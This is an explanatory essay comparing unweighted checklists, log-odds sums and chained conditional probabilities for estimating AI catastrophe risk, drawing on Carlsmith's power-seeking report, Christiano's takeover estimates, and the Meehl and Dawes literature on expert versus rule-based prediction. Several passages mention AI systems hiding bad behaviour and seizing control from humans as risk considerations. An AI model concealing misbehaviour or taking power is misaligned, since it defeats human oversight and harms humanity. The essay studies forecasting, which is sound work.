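# Unweighted checklists and explicit causal models for judging AI risk

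## What has to be combined, and the ways to combine it

Unweighted checklists and explicit causal models are two ways to combine many separate considerations into one judgment. Someone who uses a checklist counts the considerations in favor of a conclusion and subtracts the number against it. Someone who builds a causal model lists the events that would have to lead to an outcome, estimates how likely each one is given the ones before it, and multiplies the probabilities. Both methods predate concern about AI, and most of the evidence about them comes from other fields. People who study the risk of an AI catastrophe use both, although nobody has been able to measure how accurate either one is on that question.

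Anyone who reads about AI risk soon finds a dozen considerations, some suggesting that the risk is higher and others that it is lower. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, discusses many of them. Competition may push even cautious developers to deploy systems they do not trust, and more capable systems may get better at hiding bad behavior. But weaker systems will probably misbehave first, where people can catch and correct them, and a system that seeks power still has to get it and keep it against opposition. These considerations have no common unit, yet a person who has to vote, fund research or choose a career needs to combine them into one overall view.

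A building project raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose a school is adding a wing, due to open on 1 September, and in spring the principal must decide whether to rent temporary classrooms. Five facts suggest the wing will open on schedule: the contractor finished its last three jobs on time, the permits have been granted, the drawings are complete, the bank has released the money and the crew is fully staffed. Two suggest a delay: the steel comes from a single supplier with a backlog, and the spring has been wet.

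### What an existential catastrophe is

Estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe requires a definition of one. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) includes any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Carlsmith uses a shorter definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential."

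Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists a nuclear war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence level, and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves also points out that the replacement of humans by other beings need not be a catastrophe if those beings live well or bring about many good lives. An AI takeover and an existential catastrophe are therefore different events, and Carlsmith separately estimates the probability that the first would lead to the second. A person can consistently assign one probability to extinction, a higher one to existential catastrophe and another to takeover, and much apparent disagreement about "AI risk" may be about which event is meant.

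### Holistic judgment

The most common way to reach an overall estimate is holistic judgment, in which a person considers all the evidence and combines it in their head without a stated rule. Psychologists call this clinical judgment. An experienced site manager who walks around the school and says "this will be late" has made a holistic judgment.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard technique for training AI models on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). *Driverless* (Wells 2026) gives more of the lecture. By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems with their own goals would run things on Earth as humans do now, and that people would be helpless to stop them. He found it hard to say what "high" meant, but offered "something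 like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a week later, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI board on which he sits (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

So there were rough numbers behind the word "high", but they are still holistic. Christiano gave reasons for concern, including the pace of progress and the weak security of the leading laboratories, but did not present them as inputs to a formula. Someone who rates the laboratories' security higher than he does cannot tell how far to lower the 10%.

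### Weighted sums and tallies

In a 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley, Benjamin Franklin complained about judging this way. He wrote that hard cases are hard mainly because we never have all the reasons for and against in mind at once, so whichever set we happen to be thinking of prevails. His remedy was to divide half a sheet of paper into two columns, list the reasons on each side, strike out those that balanced each other, and see which side had reasons left.

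Franklin's sheet is an informal linear model, a rule that adds up predictors after multiplying each by a weight:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x stands for one consideration and is +1 if the consideration favors the conclusion, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is absent. Each w is the weight given to that consideration. In a proper linear model, an analyst fits the weights to past outcomes so that the rule predicts as well as possible. In an improper one, the weights come from intuition (as with Franklin), chance, or a decision to make them all equal.

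A tally, or unweighted checklist, is the equal case. Set every w to 1 and the formula shrinks to a count:

S = (considerations for) − (considerations against)

The school scores 5 − 2 = +3, and nobody had to decide whether the permits matter more than the weather. But choosing what goes on the list can have the same effect as weighting the items. If the principal lists the electricians, plumbers and carpenters separately instead of writing "the crew is at full strength", the score rises to +5 even though nothing on the site has changed.

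### Adding evidence in log-odds

Why should anyone add considerations up at all? Probability theory gives one justification, and it also shows what a tally takes for granted. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that reached the public only decades later, states the rule for updating them, which is Bayes' theorem:

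odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Turing called the last fraction the factor. Each independent piece of evidence contributes a factor, and the factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds.

Turing gave the example of judging whether a man died of heart failure, using statistics he admitted were probably wrong. One man in five dies of it, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. The man died in bed, which is 8/3 times as likely if the cause was heart failure. His father died of heart failure (12/5 times as likely), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10 times). Turing's unit, the deciban, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of a factor, so these three factors are 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, which add up to 18.1. Subtracting 6 for the starting odds leaves 12.1, or about 16 to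 1 in favor of heart failure.

Now suppose that every consideration has the same strength: each one in favor multiplies the odds by some number k, and each one against divides them by k. Then

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + S × log k

and S is exactly the tally. A tally is what the log-odds sum becomes when all the considerations are equally strong and all are independent. Turing remarked that in products of thousands of factors large groups may be equal, and within such a group counting loses nothing.

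Both conditions fail for the school. Independence means that, among projects that finish on time, knowing one consideration doesn't help you predict another, and the same is true among projects that finish late. But perhaps the bank released the money because the contractor had a good record, in which case the list includes the record twice. As for strength, suppose the odds start even and k is 1.5. If all seven considerations have that strength, the odds become about 3.4 to 1, a 77% chance of finishing on time. If the steel backlog is much more serious than the rest and divides the odds by 20, the chance is 20%, although the tally is still +3.

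### Chained estimates

A chained estimate starts from events instead of evidence. The forecaster splits the outcome into stages and multiplies the probability of each stage given the earlier ones. A probability on the assumption that something else is true is a conditional probability, and for three stages the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule of probability holds for any three events, whether or not they are independent, so any error in a chained estimate comes from the choice of stages or the probabilities assigned to them.

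*Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, has an example that fits the school. A nearly complete building must pass an electrical test and a plumbing test, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a heating test with the same chance lowers it to 22%. The building will probably be late even though each test will probably be on time. GAO's auditors also describe a Coast Guard ship with 57 strands of work that all had to finish before one milestone. If each strand had an independent 99% chance of being on time, the milestone would have a 56% chance of being on time.

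GAO's arithmetic treats the tests as independent. If the same crew prepares both, an electrical test that finishes on time makes an on-time plumbing test more likely. The second number in the formula is the chance that the plumbing test finishes on time given that the electrical test did, so it should be higher than 60%. If it is 85%, the chance of both finishing on time is 51%, which is 15 percentage points higher than if the tests were independent.

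Each stage still needs a probability, which may be a guess. Turing once estimated the probability that an unfamiliar cipher had a rule fixing two particular letters in the 17th and 18th places. He multiplied 1/500 for there being a rule of this type ("a complete guess"), 1/15 for those positions and 1/676 for those letters, and got about 1 in 5,000,000. He added that such a figure was more usually stated without explanation. That would be a holistic judgment, which the chain divides into smaller ones. This is useful because some of the smaller judgments are better supported than others. Turing thought the 1/676 was hardly a guess at all, so a colleague who doubted the result would know to question the 1/500 first.

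Carlsmith's report applies the method to AI with six premises. He preferred probabilities to phrases such as "significant risk" because they make disagreement easier to locate. Christiano, for example, told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if development does not slow, and a takeover risk significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. If a takeover that soon requires superintelligence, the two figures imply that the chance of takeover given superintelligence is well over 30%. A critic can then say whether they disagree about how fast AI is improving or about whether people could control the result.

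A chain covers one route to an outcome. Finishing on time is conjunctive because every step has to go right, while finishing late is disjunctive because any one delay is enough. In GAO's two-test example, the chance of finishing late is 64%: 24% that only the electrical test is late, 24% that only the plumbing test is, and 16% that both are. Writers on AI disagree about which description suits a catastrophe. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith, who holds that six conditions must all be met, with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who holds that any of several would be enough. It adds that a real disaster may combine the two, requiring either A and B together or C alone. Any route that a chain leaves out can only raise the true probability, which is why Carlsmith calls his own estimate a lower bound.

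### Compensation

Strength in one place can make up for weakness in another when the items are added, but not when their probabilities are multiplied. Suppose the steel supplier goes bankrupt and no other firm can deliver before October. The chance that the steel arrives in time drops to perhaps 1%, and the chance of opening on 1 September can be no higher than that, however good the crew and however complete the drawings. The tally stays at +3 because the steel was already listed as a minus.

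The log-odds sum lies somewhere in between. Its factors can be larger than 1, so good evidence can offset bad, but one factor of 1/1000 will outweigh a handful of weak ones in the other direction. With equal weights, no single item can outweigh several others. In a chain of stages, no probability is larger than 1, so adding a stage can never raise the result.

The right structure depends on whether the items are requirements or evidence. The arrival of the steel is a requirement, but the contractor's record is evidence, since a contractor with a bad record may still finish on time. Lists of considerations about AI usually contain both. A takeover requires AI systems to become able to overpower human opposition, while a race between developers is evidence that bears on several stages at once. Someone who tallies requirements subtracts only one point when there is strong reason to think that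 an essential step will never happen. Someone who multiplies pieces of evidence as though they were requirements makes the opposite mistake and gets a small number merely because the list is long.

### Scores, probabilities and missing outcomes

A tally gives a score that can rank cases. A school district with ten projects, for example, could send its inspector first to the one with the lowest score. But the principal, who has to decide whether to rent temporary classrooms, needs a probability, which a chain gives. If the classrooms cost $20,000 and having none in September would cost $100,000, renting is worthwhile when the chance of delay is above 20%.

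To turn +3 into a probability, the principal needs two more numbers: the odds before any of the considerations came in, and the strength k of each one. The chance that the wing opens on time then varies a great deal:

| Starting odds of finishing on time | Each consideration worth k = 1.2 | Each worth k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 63% | 89% |
| 1 to 4 | 30% | 67% |

Renting is a waste of money only in the top right cell. Professional schedulers get their probabilities by simulation. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a project whose simulation gave it a 5 to 10% chance of finishing by 14 December 2011, since that date fell between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulated completion dates.

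A ranking is less useful for judging the risk of AI catastrophe because there is only one world to judge. It could still help compare policies, companies or years, but it cannot establish whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

An analyst could collect records of several hundred past school building projects, note which considerations applied to each, fit the weights, and check how often a project with a score of +3 opened on time. No such records exist for existential catastrophe, because humanity has not suffered one, and an analyst cannot learn which considerations predict an outcome from cases in which it never varies. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, and even a takeover that people survived would be hard to record. Greaves observes that if existential catastrophe is defined by how much of the future's value is actually lost, people living just after a seemingly permanent takeover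 could not be certain that it was one, since it might yet prove short-lived.

Every checklist for AI catastrophe is therefore an improper linear model, and the last stages of every chain depend on judgment. But people can check the early stages while there is still time to revise the rest. One example is Carlsmith's first premise, that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.

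## Fixed rules against expert judgment

Most people judge AI risk holistically, so the first question is whether a tally or a chained estimate would do better. Psychologists have compared experts with fixed rules for almost a century. They have never done so for AI catastrophe, but their results for parole, college grades, psychiatric diagnosis, bankruptcy and much else are unusually consistent.

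### Meehl's question

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the standard way to compare expert judgment with fixed rules in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An expert and a rule receive the same information about a case, and each predicts which of a few possible outcomes will occur, such as whether a man on parole will commit another crime. The aim is to find out which predicts more accurately. Psychologists call the rule's prediction mechanical because the same inputs always produce the same output. The rule can be a regression equation or a simple count.

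Meehl compared ways of combining information of any kind. An equation can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn, just as a psychiatrist can sum up a page of test scores in his head. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, and that a rule may need someone to observe the patient and write down what matters. Meehl's comparison begins once those observations are recorded.

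In the earliest study he found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and type of offense, that bore on whether a man released from an Illinois prison would offend again. Burgess then counted how many were in each man's favor. Recht reports that of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors, one offended again. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess knew which men had offended again, so he could work out a probability for each score, whereas the school principal had to guess two extra numbers to get one.

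Prison psychiatrists had judged the same men. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* collects passages of Meehl's book in which two psychiatrists' predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also set doubtful cases aside, which the count could not. Recht gives different figures for the count, 86% for successes and 51% for failures, using a cut-off of ten favorable factors. By Recht's figures, the count equaled or beat both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction, but by Meehl's it was slightly worse at predicting success and much better at predicting failure.

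### What the reviews found

By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 studies comparing fixed rules with expert judgment, depending on how strict he was about which to include. In all but one, the rule was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. He thought it was too early to state a general law because nearly all the studies concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis.

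In one study, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin asked counselors at the University of Minnesota to predict the grades of 162 freshmen. A clerk also predicted the grades, using an equation with two inputs, high school rank and an aptitude test score. The counselors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and a personal interview. For women, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.69 for the counselors and 0.70 for the equation. For men, it was 0.35 for the counselors and 0.45 for the equation.

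Four decades later, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. Grove and Meehl looked for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted human behavior or health by both expert judgment and a fixed rule and gave the accuracy of each. They left out studies that applied the rule to different people than the experts judged, since one group might have been easier to predict. In most of the studies they kept, the experts had more information than the rule used, and in none did they have less.

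Grove and Meehl counted a study as favoring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favored the rule, 64 were roughly even and 8 favored the experts. They had hoped to find the areas where experts do better, but those eight studies had no subject or profession in common.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) presents the full analysis. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16%, depending on the method of comparison. The 1996 count of 64 wins and 8 losses comes to 47% and 6%, which are the figures in those ranges most favorable to the rules.

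A second team, led by Stefanía Ægisdóttir, published a review in 2006. In its strictest sample, with 48 comparisons, statistical rules were 13% more accurate than the experts. Recht reports that 52% of the comparisons favored the rule, 38% were about even and 10% favored the experts.

A rule is rarely worse than an expert, and perhaps half the time it is not much better. When the two perform about equally well, Grove and Meehl would choose the rule because it is cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. That saving matters much less to someone who wants one good estimate of AI risk than to a hospital with thousands of patients.

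The type of rule made some difference. Grove and Meehl found that weighted linear models did best and that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. Under the right conditions, though, equal weights can perform nearly as well as fitted ones.

### Why experts lose information

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Dawes (1979) describes the study in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients eventually died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each patient survived. The correlations were close to zero, and some had the wrong sign. But a regression equation based on the features the same doctors had coded did predict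 survival.

The doctors had therefore noticed and recorded what mattered, but lost that information when they combined it into an overall rating. Dawes concluded more generally that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because they were rating severity and the equation was fitted to survival. A study of casework that Meehl described mostly avoids this problem. Skilled readers rated a number of factors from clients' first interviews, and a crude formula combining the ratings had a validity of 0.52 on 47 new cases. The same readers' direct predictions of which clients would make progress had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

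Adding up the items is hard partly because they have no common unit. Dawes asks how an admissions officer should compare an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Nearly everyone agrees that a higher grade average should make up for a lower test score, but few people know by how much.

Experts also lose accuracy because they are inconsistent. An expert who reaches different conclusions from the same facts on two days must be wrong at least once. Psychologists have tested the effect of inconsistency by fitting a linear model to an expert's past judgments, then comparing the expert's accuracy with that of the model, which applies the same weights to every case. Lewis Goldberg did this for 29 clinical psychologists who used a personality test to distinguish neurosis from psychosis. In 26 of the 29 comparisons, the model was more accurate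 than the psychologist. Robert Libby found an apparent exception among 43 bank loan officers, who correctly classified 74% of firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, against 72% for their models. Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios in Libby's data, and most of the models became more accurate than the loan officers.

A fixed rule can beat expert judgment even when its inputs are subjective. In 1941, Wittman built a 30-item scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock. Some items were highly speculative readings of the patient's character, and Wittman set the weights by judgment. Over 343 patients in five outcome groups, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff had also helped judge each patient's outcome, which should have raised their score.

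### An advantage built into the scoring

Recht thinks that the result is close to true by definition once the contest is scored on averages. Suppose that 100 parolees have identical files and that 30 of them will offend again. A forecaster gives each man a probability p, and the penalty is (p − y)², where y is 1 if he offends and 0 if he does not. This penalty is called the Brier score. If the forecaster gives all 100 men the same p, the average penalty is

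0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21

which is lowest when p is 0.3, the group's actual rate. Now suppose an expert has hunches and gives half the men 10% and the other half 50%. The files are identical, so unless the hunches draw on something outside them, both halves will offend at about 30% and the average penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.25. The best prediction from a given file is always some fixed function of that file.

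The theorem is correct, but it shows only that there is a rule at least as good as any expert with the same data. Finding that rule takes a record of past cases that resemble the future ones. Recht says this too, and notes that prediction rules quickly become less accurate when the population changes. Without any record, the theorem gives no reason to prefer a made-up rule to an expert's judgment.

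The older studies are more useful here. Meehl noted that only seven of the multivariable studies in his 1954 review used weights fitted by an efficient method. The other eight set weights by judgment or another makeshift method, which made their rules improper linear models, as any checklist for AI catastrophe has to be. These rules were still competitive with the experts, though in fields where people had a fair idea which facts mattered and in which direction.

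### Broken legs

Experts can reply that they sometimes know relevant facts that a fixed rule leaves out. Meehl supplied the standard example. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies on a Friday night, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for injuries, so its estimate will be far too high, while a friend who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero.

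Meehl accepted that experts can notice facts that a formula leaves out, such as a broken leg. He asked only that, when a clinician calls a case an exception, someone check how often he was right when he said so before. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost certain in its effect, while the reasons experts give for overruling a formula usually have none of those properties.

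Similarly, in an older study of 14 counselors and 543 freshmen that Meehl also reviewed, counselors who were told the formula's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the evidence was borderline. In intensive care, where doctors can see the patient and the standard scoring systems use only a short list of measurements, the doctors' extra knowledge does seem to help. In 12 observational studies taken together, doctors were better than the scoring systems at predicting, within 24 hours of admission, which patients would die, although neither was very accurate.

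A single decisive fact, such as a broken leg or the steel supplier's bankruptcy, can settle a chained estimate but barely changes a tally. A mistaken belief can affect the chain just as much. If a forecaster wrongly believes that one step toward catastrophe is almost impossible, their final estimate will be very low however carefully they estimate the other steps. Nobody can check how often people who make such claims about AI catastrophe have been right.

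### Poor judges, early outcomes and unique cases

Later evidence gives little support to the idea that the experts in these studies were simply not very good. Meehl had raised this possibility himself, complaining that the clinician in the literature was "a shadowy figure" and that only five studies reported results for each clinician separately. Grove and Meehl found that experience and years of training made almost no difference to how experts fared against a rule. In the study of 14 counselors, 11 were less accurate than the formula. The other three were more accurate, but not by enough to rule out luck.

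Even if some judges are better than others, people have to identify them before the outcomes are known. For predictions of college grades, they can do this by recording each judge's accuracy for a few years. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophe, so trusting the best judges means trusting people for their arguments or their reputation.

Another complaint is that most of the outcomes were short-term, such as grades at the end of a term or a patient's condition after a course of treatment. An expert might predict those poorly and still predict long-term outcomes well. Einhorn's study is some evidence against this, because he followed patients until they died and the overall ratings still failed. But it covers one disease on the time scale of a human life, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of an unprecedented change in the world.

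Another objection to fixed rules is that each person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Whether he reoffends depends on the pattern of his own life. Grove and Meehl answer with a game of Russian roulette. A dictator offers you two revolvers, one with five bullets in its six chambers and one with a single bullet. Even though you will play only once, you would be foolish to say that the odds don't apply to you.

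That is a good answer to Allport, but it depends on knowing how many bullets there are, and people disagree about that number for AI. Grove and Meehl acknowledge a related difficulty even for ordinary patients, since the same man belongs to many groups with different rates and somebody has to choose among them. The choice is much wider for AI, which one could compare with earlier technologies, the arrival of a more capable species, or nothing at all, and get very different starting odds.

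### People and algorithms together

Many professionals say that they use both fixed rules and expert judgment. Grove and Meehl rejected this because the two methods can disagree, and a dental school can't both admit and reject the same applicant. Their objection is weaker when the answer is a probability, because someone with a holistic estimate of 10% and a chained estimate of 2% can settle on a number in between.

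Recent experiments have measured whether people do this well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

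When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, giving people the final decision lowered performance by 0.54. One research team ran the same experiment on several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

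These AI systems were far more complicated than Burgess's count, and today's are much more capable again, so the exact sizes of the effects will not last. But the pattern is old. In the study of 14 counselors, the poor predictors improved to the level of the good ones once they could use the actuarial table. According to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), the practical question is often whether people's judgment can improve on the best algorithm available, rather than whether they beat an algorithm on average. On AI risk, nobody can tell whether the expert or the formula is more accurate, so a person who adjusts a chained estimate because the answer feels wrong might improve it, as in the bird classification task, or make it worse, as in the hotel review task.

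### What carries over to AI risk

Each of the studies covered many similar cases. Burgess had 3,000 parolees, by Grove and Meehl's count, and Einhorn had 193 patients. With that many cases, researchers can detect when one method is right slightly more often than another. But humanity will develop superhuman AI for the first time only once, and a method that is better on average could easily do worse on a single case.

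The researchers also knew how every case had turned out, so they could tell that the rule had predicted better than the experts. Any claim that holistic estimates of AI catastrophe are less accurate than checklists or causal models is an inference from other fields.

Judgments of AI risk also lack shared inputs. The counselors and the clerk both had the same two numbers for every student, but people who disagree about AI often disagree about what belongs on the list. According to Dawes, choosing the list is what experts are good at, so a rule applied to a badly chosen list could well do worse than an expert with no written list.

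Many of these studies also measured a different kind of accuracy, counting how often people or rules correctly predicted what would happen. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), which discusses the 1989 review, warns that such counts reveal little about who is better at assessing probabilities. The gap between these two skills is especially wide for AI. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% would both predict, if they had to choose, that no catastrophe will happen. They would get the same score, even though the difference between their estimates is what a government or a voter wants to know about.

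The doctors' trouble in combining what they had seen probably carries over to judging AI risk. It doesn't seem specific to biopsies, and the considerations about AI are more numerous and harder to compare than test scores and grades. There is also less feedback to learn from. That is a fair reason to give a purely holistic figure, such as Christiano's 10% for the next year, less weight than his expertise alone would suggest. A parole board has a stronger reason, because it can check predictions against outcomes.

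Research comparing fixed rules with expert judgment gives no reason to prefer tallies to chains of probabilities, since adding up plus and minus ones and multiplying six probabilities are both fixed rules. The closest comparison in this literature is between formulas in which one factor changes the effect of another, as in any product, and formulas in which it doesn't. Grove and Meehl found the first kind better on average, but nearly all of the difference came from one very large study by Goldberg. Without that study, the gap was about two percentage points. None of the formulas they describe was a chain of conditional probabilities.

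A chain also leaves much of the combining to human judgment. To assign a probability to Carlsmith's first premise, a forecaster has to weigh the pace of research, the cost of computing and the difficulty of strategic planning, and the method doesn't explain how. Experiments on splitting judgments directly test whether several small judgments of this kind are more accurate than one large one. With a tally, the forecaster judges only whether each consideration raises or lowers the risk, which is closer to what Einhorn's doctors did well. But Einhorn used data on 193 deaths to estimate how much each feature mattered, and there are no comparable data for weighting considerations about AI.

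## Why equal weights can match fitted weights

Fitting weights requires a record of outcomes, so nobody can fit them for a checklist about AI catastrophe. In the 1970s, Robyn Dawes found that in most of the data he studied, a rule that gave every predictor the same weight did about as well as one with fitted weights, and sometimes better. But this result depends on several conditions that a checklist about AI may not meet.

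### Dawes's random weights

Dawes wanted to explain why linear models of experts, such as Goldberg's models of 29 psychologists, predict better than the experts themselves. In 1971 he thought that experts apply sound principles inconsistently because they get tired or bored, and that a model extracts those principles. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote that he had been wrong. If the model worked by capturing an expert's principles, the expert's weights ought to do better than arbitrary ones. So he asked a research assistant to build 10,000 models for each data set using random weights, fixing only the signs so that each predictor counted in the right direction.

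Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes repeated it in his 1979 paper on improper linear models. The figures are validities, meaning correlations between predictions and outcomes.

| Prediction task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
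| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

On the whole, random weights did about as well as weights taken from the experts, which suggests that the experts' judgments of relative importance added little once each weight had the right sign. Equal weights did better than both in every row. They must beat the average random model, because averaging all the random models gives the equal-weight model, and an average of several valid predictions is more valid than a typical single prediction.

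The comparison with fitted weights is closer. Equal weights did better on new cases in three of the four rows that have a figure, but two of those three cover the same 90 students and grades, so equal weights did better in two of three data sets.

In the best-known case, psychology professors at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students in the spring of 1969, two to five years after the students had arrived. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from the Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grade average and selectivity of the undergraduate college in each student's application. An equal-weight sum of the three correlated 0.48 with the professors' ratings, while the admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19.

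That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could evaluate its ratings on only 23 of the 111 students, and with 23 students a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.55. The committee had also admitted everyone in the sample partly because of those ratings, so the ratings varied less and could predict less. Dawes estimated the fitted weights on half the students, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.48 could easily be chance. The table supports the claim that equal weights are usually not much worse than fitted ones more strongly than the claim that they are superior.

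### The validity of a sum

A short derivation shows why adding up weak predictors works. We standardize the outcome and each of M predictors by subtracting the variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every variable then has a variance of 1, and the covariance of any two is their correlation. We write r₁ to r_M for the predictors' validities and r̄ for the average correlation between pairs of predictors.

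The covariance of the sum with the outcome is r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M. The variance of the sum is M, one for each predictor, plus r̄ for each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

validity of the sum = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

Four predictors that each have a validity of 0.3 are individually weak. If they are uncorrelated, their sum has a validity of 1.2/√4 = 0.60, twice that of any one alone. If their average correlation is 0.2, the sum has a validity of 1.2/√6.4 = 0.47. If it is 0.8, the validity is 1.2/√13.6 = 0.33, and the other three predictors have added almost nothing to the first.

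A longer list doesn't help much in that last case. Forty predictors, each with a validity of 0.3, have a joint validity of only 0.33 if their average correlation is 0.8, compared with 0.64 if it is 0.2. Arguments about AI that rest on a shared premise are closer to the highly correlated list.

### The flat maximum

The formula gives the validity of equal weights, but not how much better the best weights would be. If the best weights have a validity of R, any other weighted sum of the same predictors has a validity of R times its correlation with the best sum. Different weighted sums tend to be highly correlated, so using other weights usually lowers validity only slightly.

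Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, where X and Y are standardized and uncorrelated. The covariance of the two sums is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so they correlate 4/5 = 0.80. Someone who gets the two weights exactly backwards therefore keeps 80% of the best possible validity, while someone who uses X + Y keeps 95%, whichever sum is right. The psychologists Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards called this a flat maximum, because a graph of accuracy against the weights has a broad plateau at the top.

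When the predictors are positively correlated, changing their weights affects the predictions even less. If X and Y are standardized and correlate 0.5, then 2X + Y and X + 2Y correlate 0.93. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated predictors, virtually any positive weights give the same predictions.

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) estimates the loss from using equal weights. It takes k uncorrelated predictors whose true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and gives each a weight of 0.5. The expected loss is k/48 of the variance in the outcome, or about 2% of the variance for each predictor. The paper gives k/96 because its integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution, which is 2 over that range.

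Two percent is still small, but partly because the example is so favorable. Three uncorrelated predictors with weights in that range would explain about 80% of the variance on average, and few problems in psychology or politics are that predictable. Wainer says the result is the same for any range of width 0.5, but between 0 and 0.5 the same 2% is a quarter of what the best weights would explain.

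Equal weights can do badly when one predictor matters much more than the others. Suppose that four uncorrelated predictors have true weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1. The equal-weight sum then correlates only 0.64 with the correctly weighted sum, and a forecaster would do better to use the first predictor alone. In Libby's bankruptcy data, the ratio of assets to liabilities by itself classified 80% of the firms correctly, against about 78% for fitted models. Hogarth and Karelaia showed mathematically that whether one variable beats several depends on how much the predictors differ in validity and how strongly they correlate. For the school wing, a steel backlog that divides the odds by 20 is a dominant predictor of this kind.

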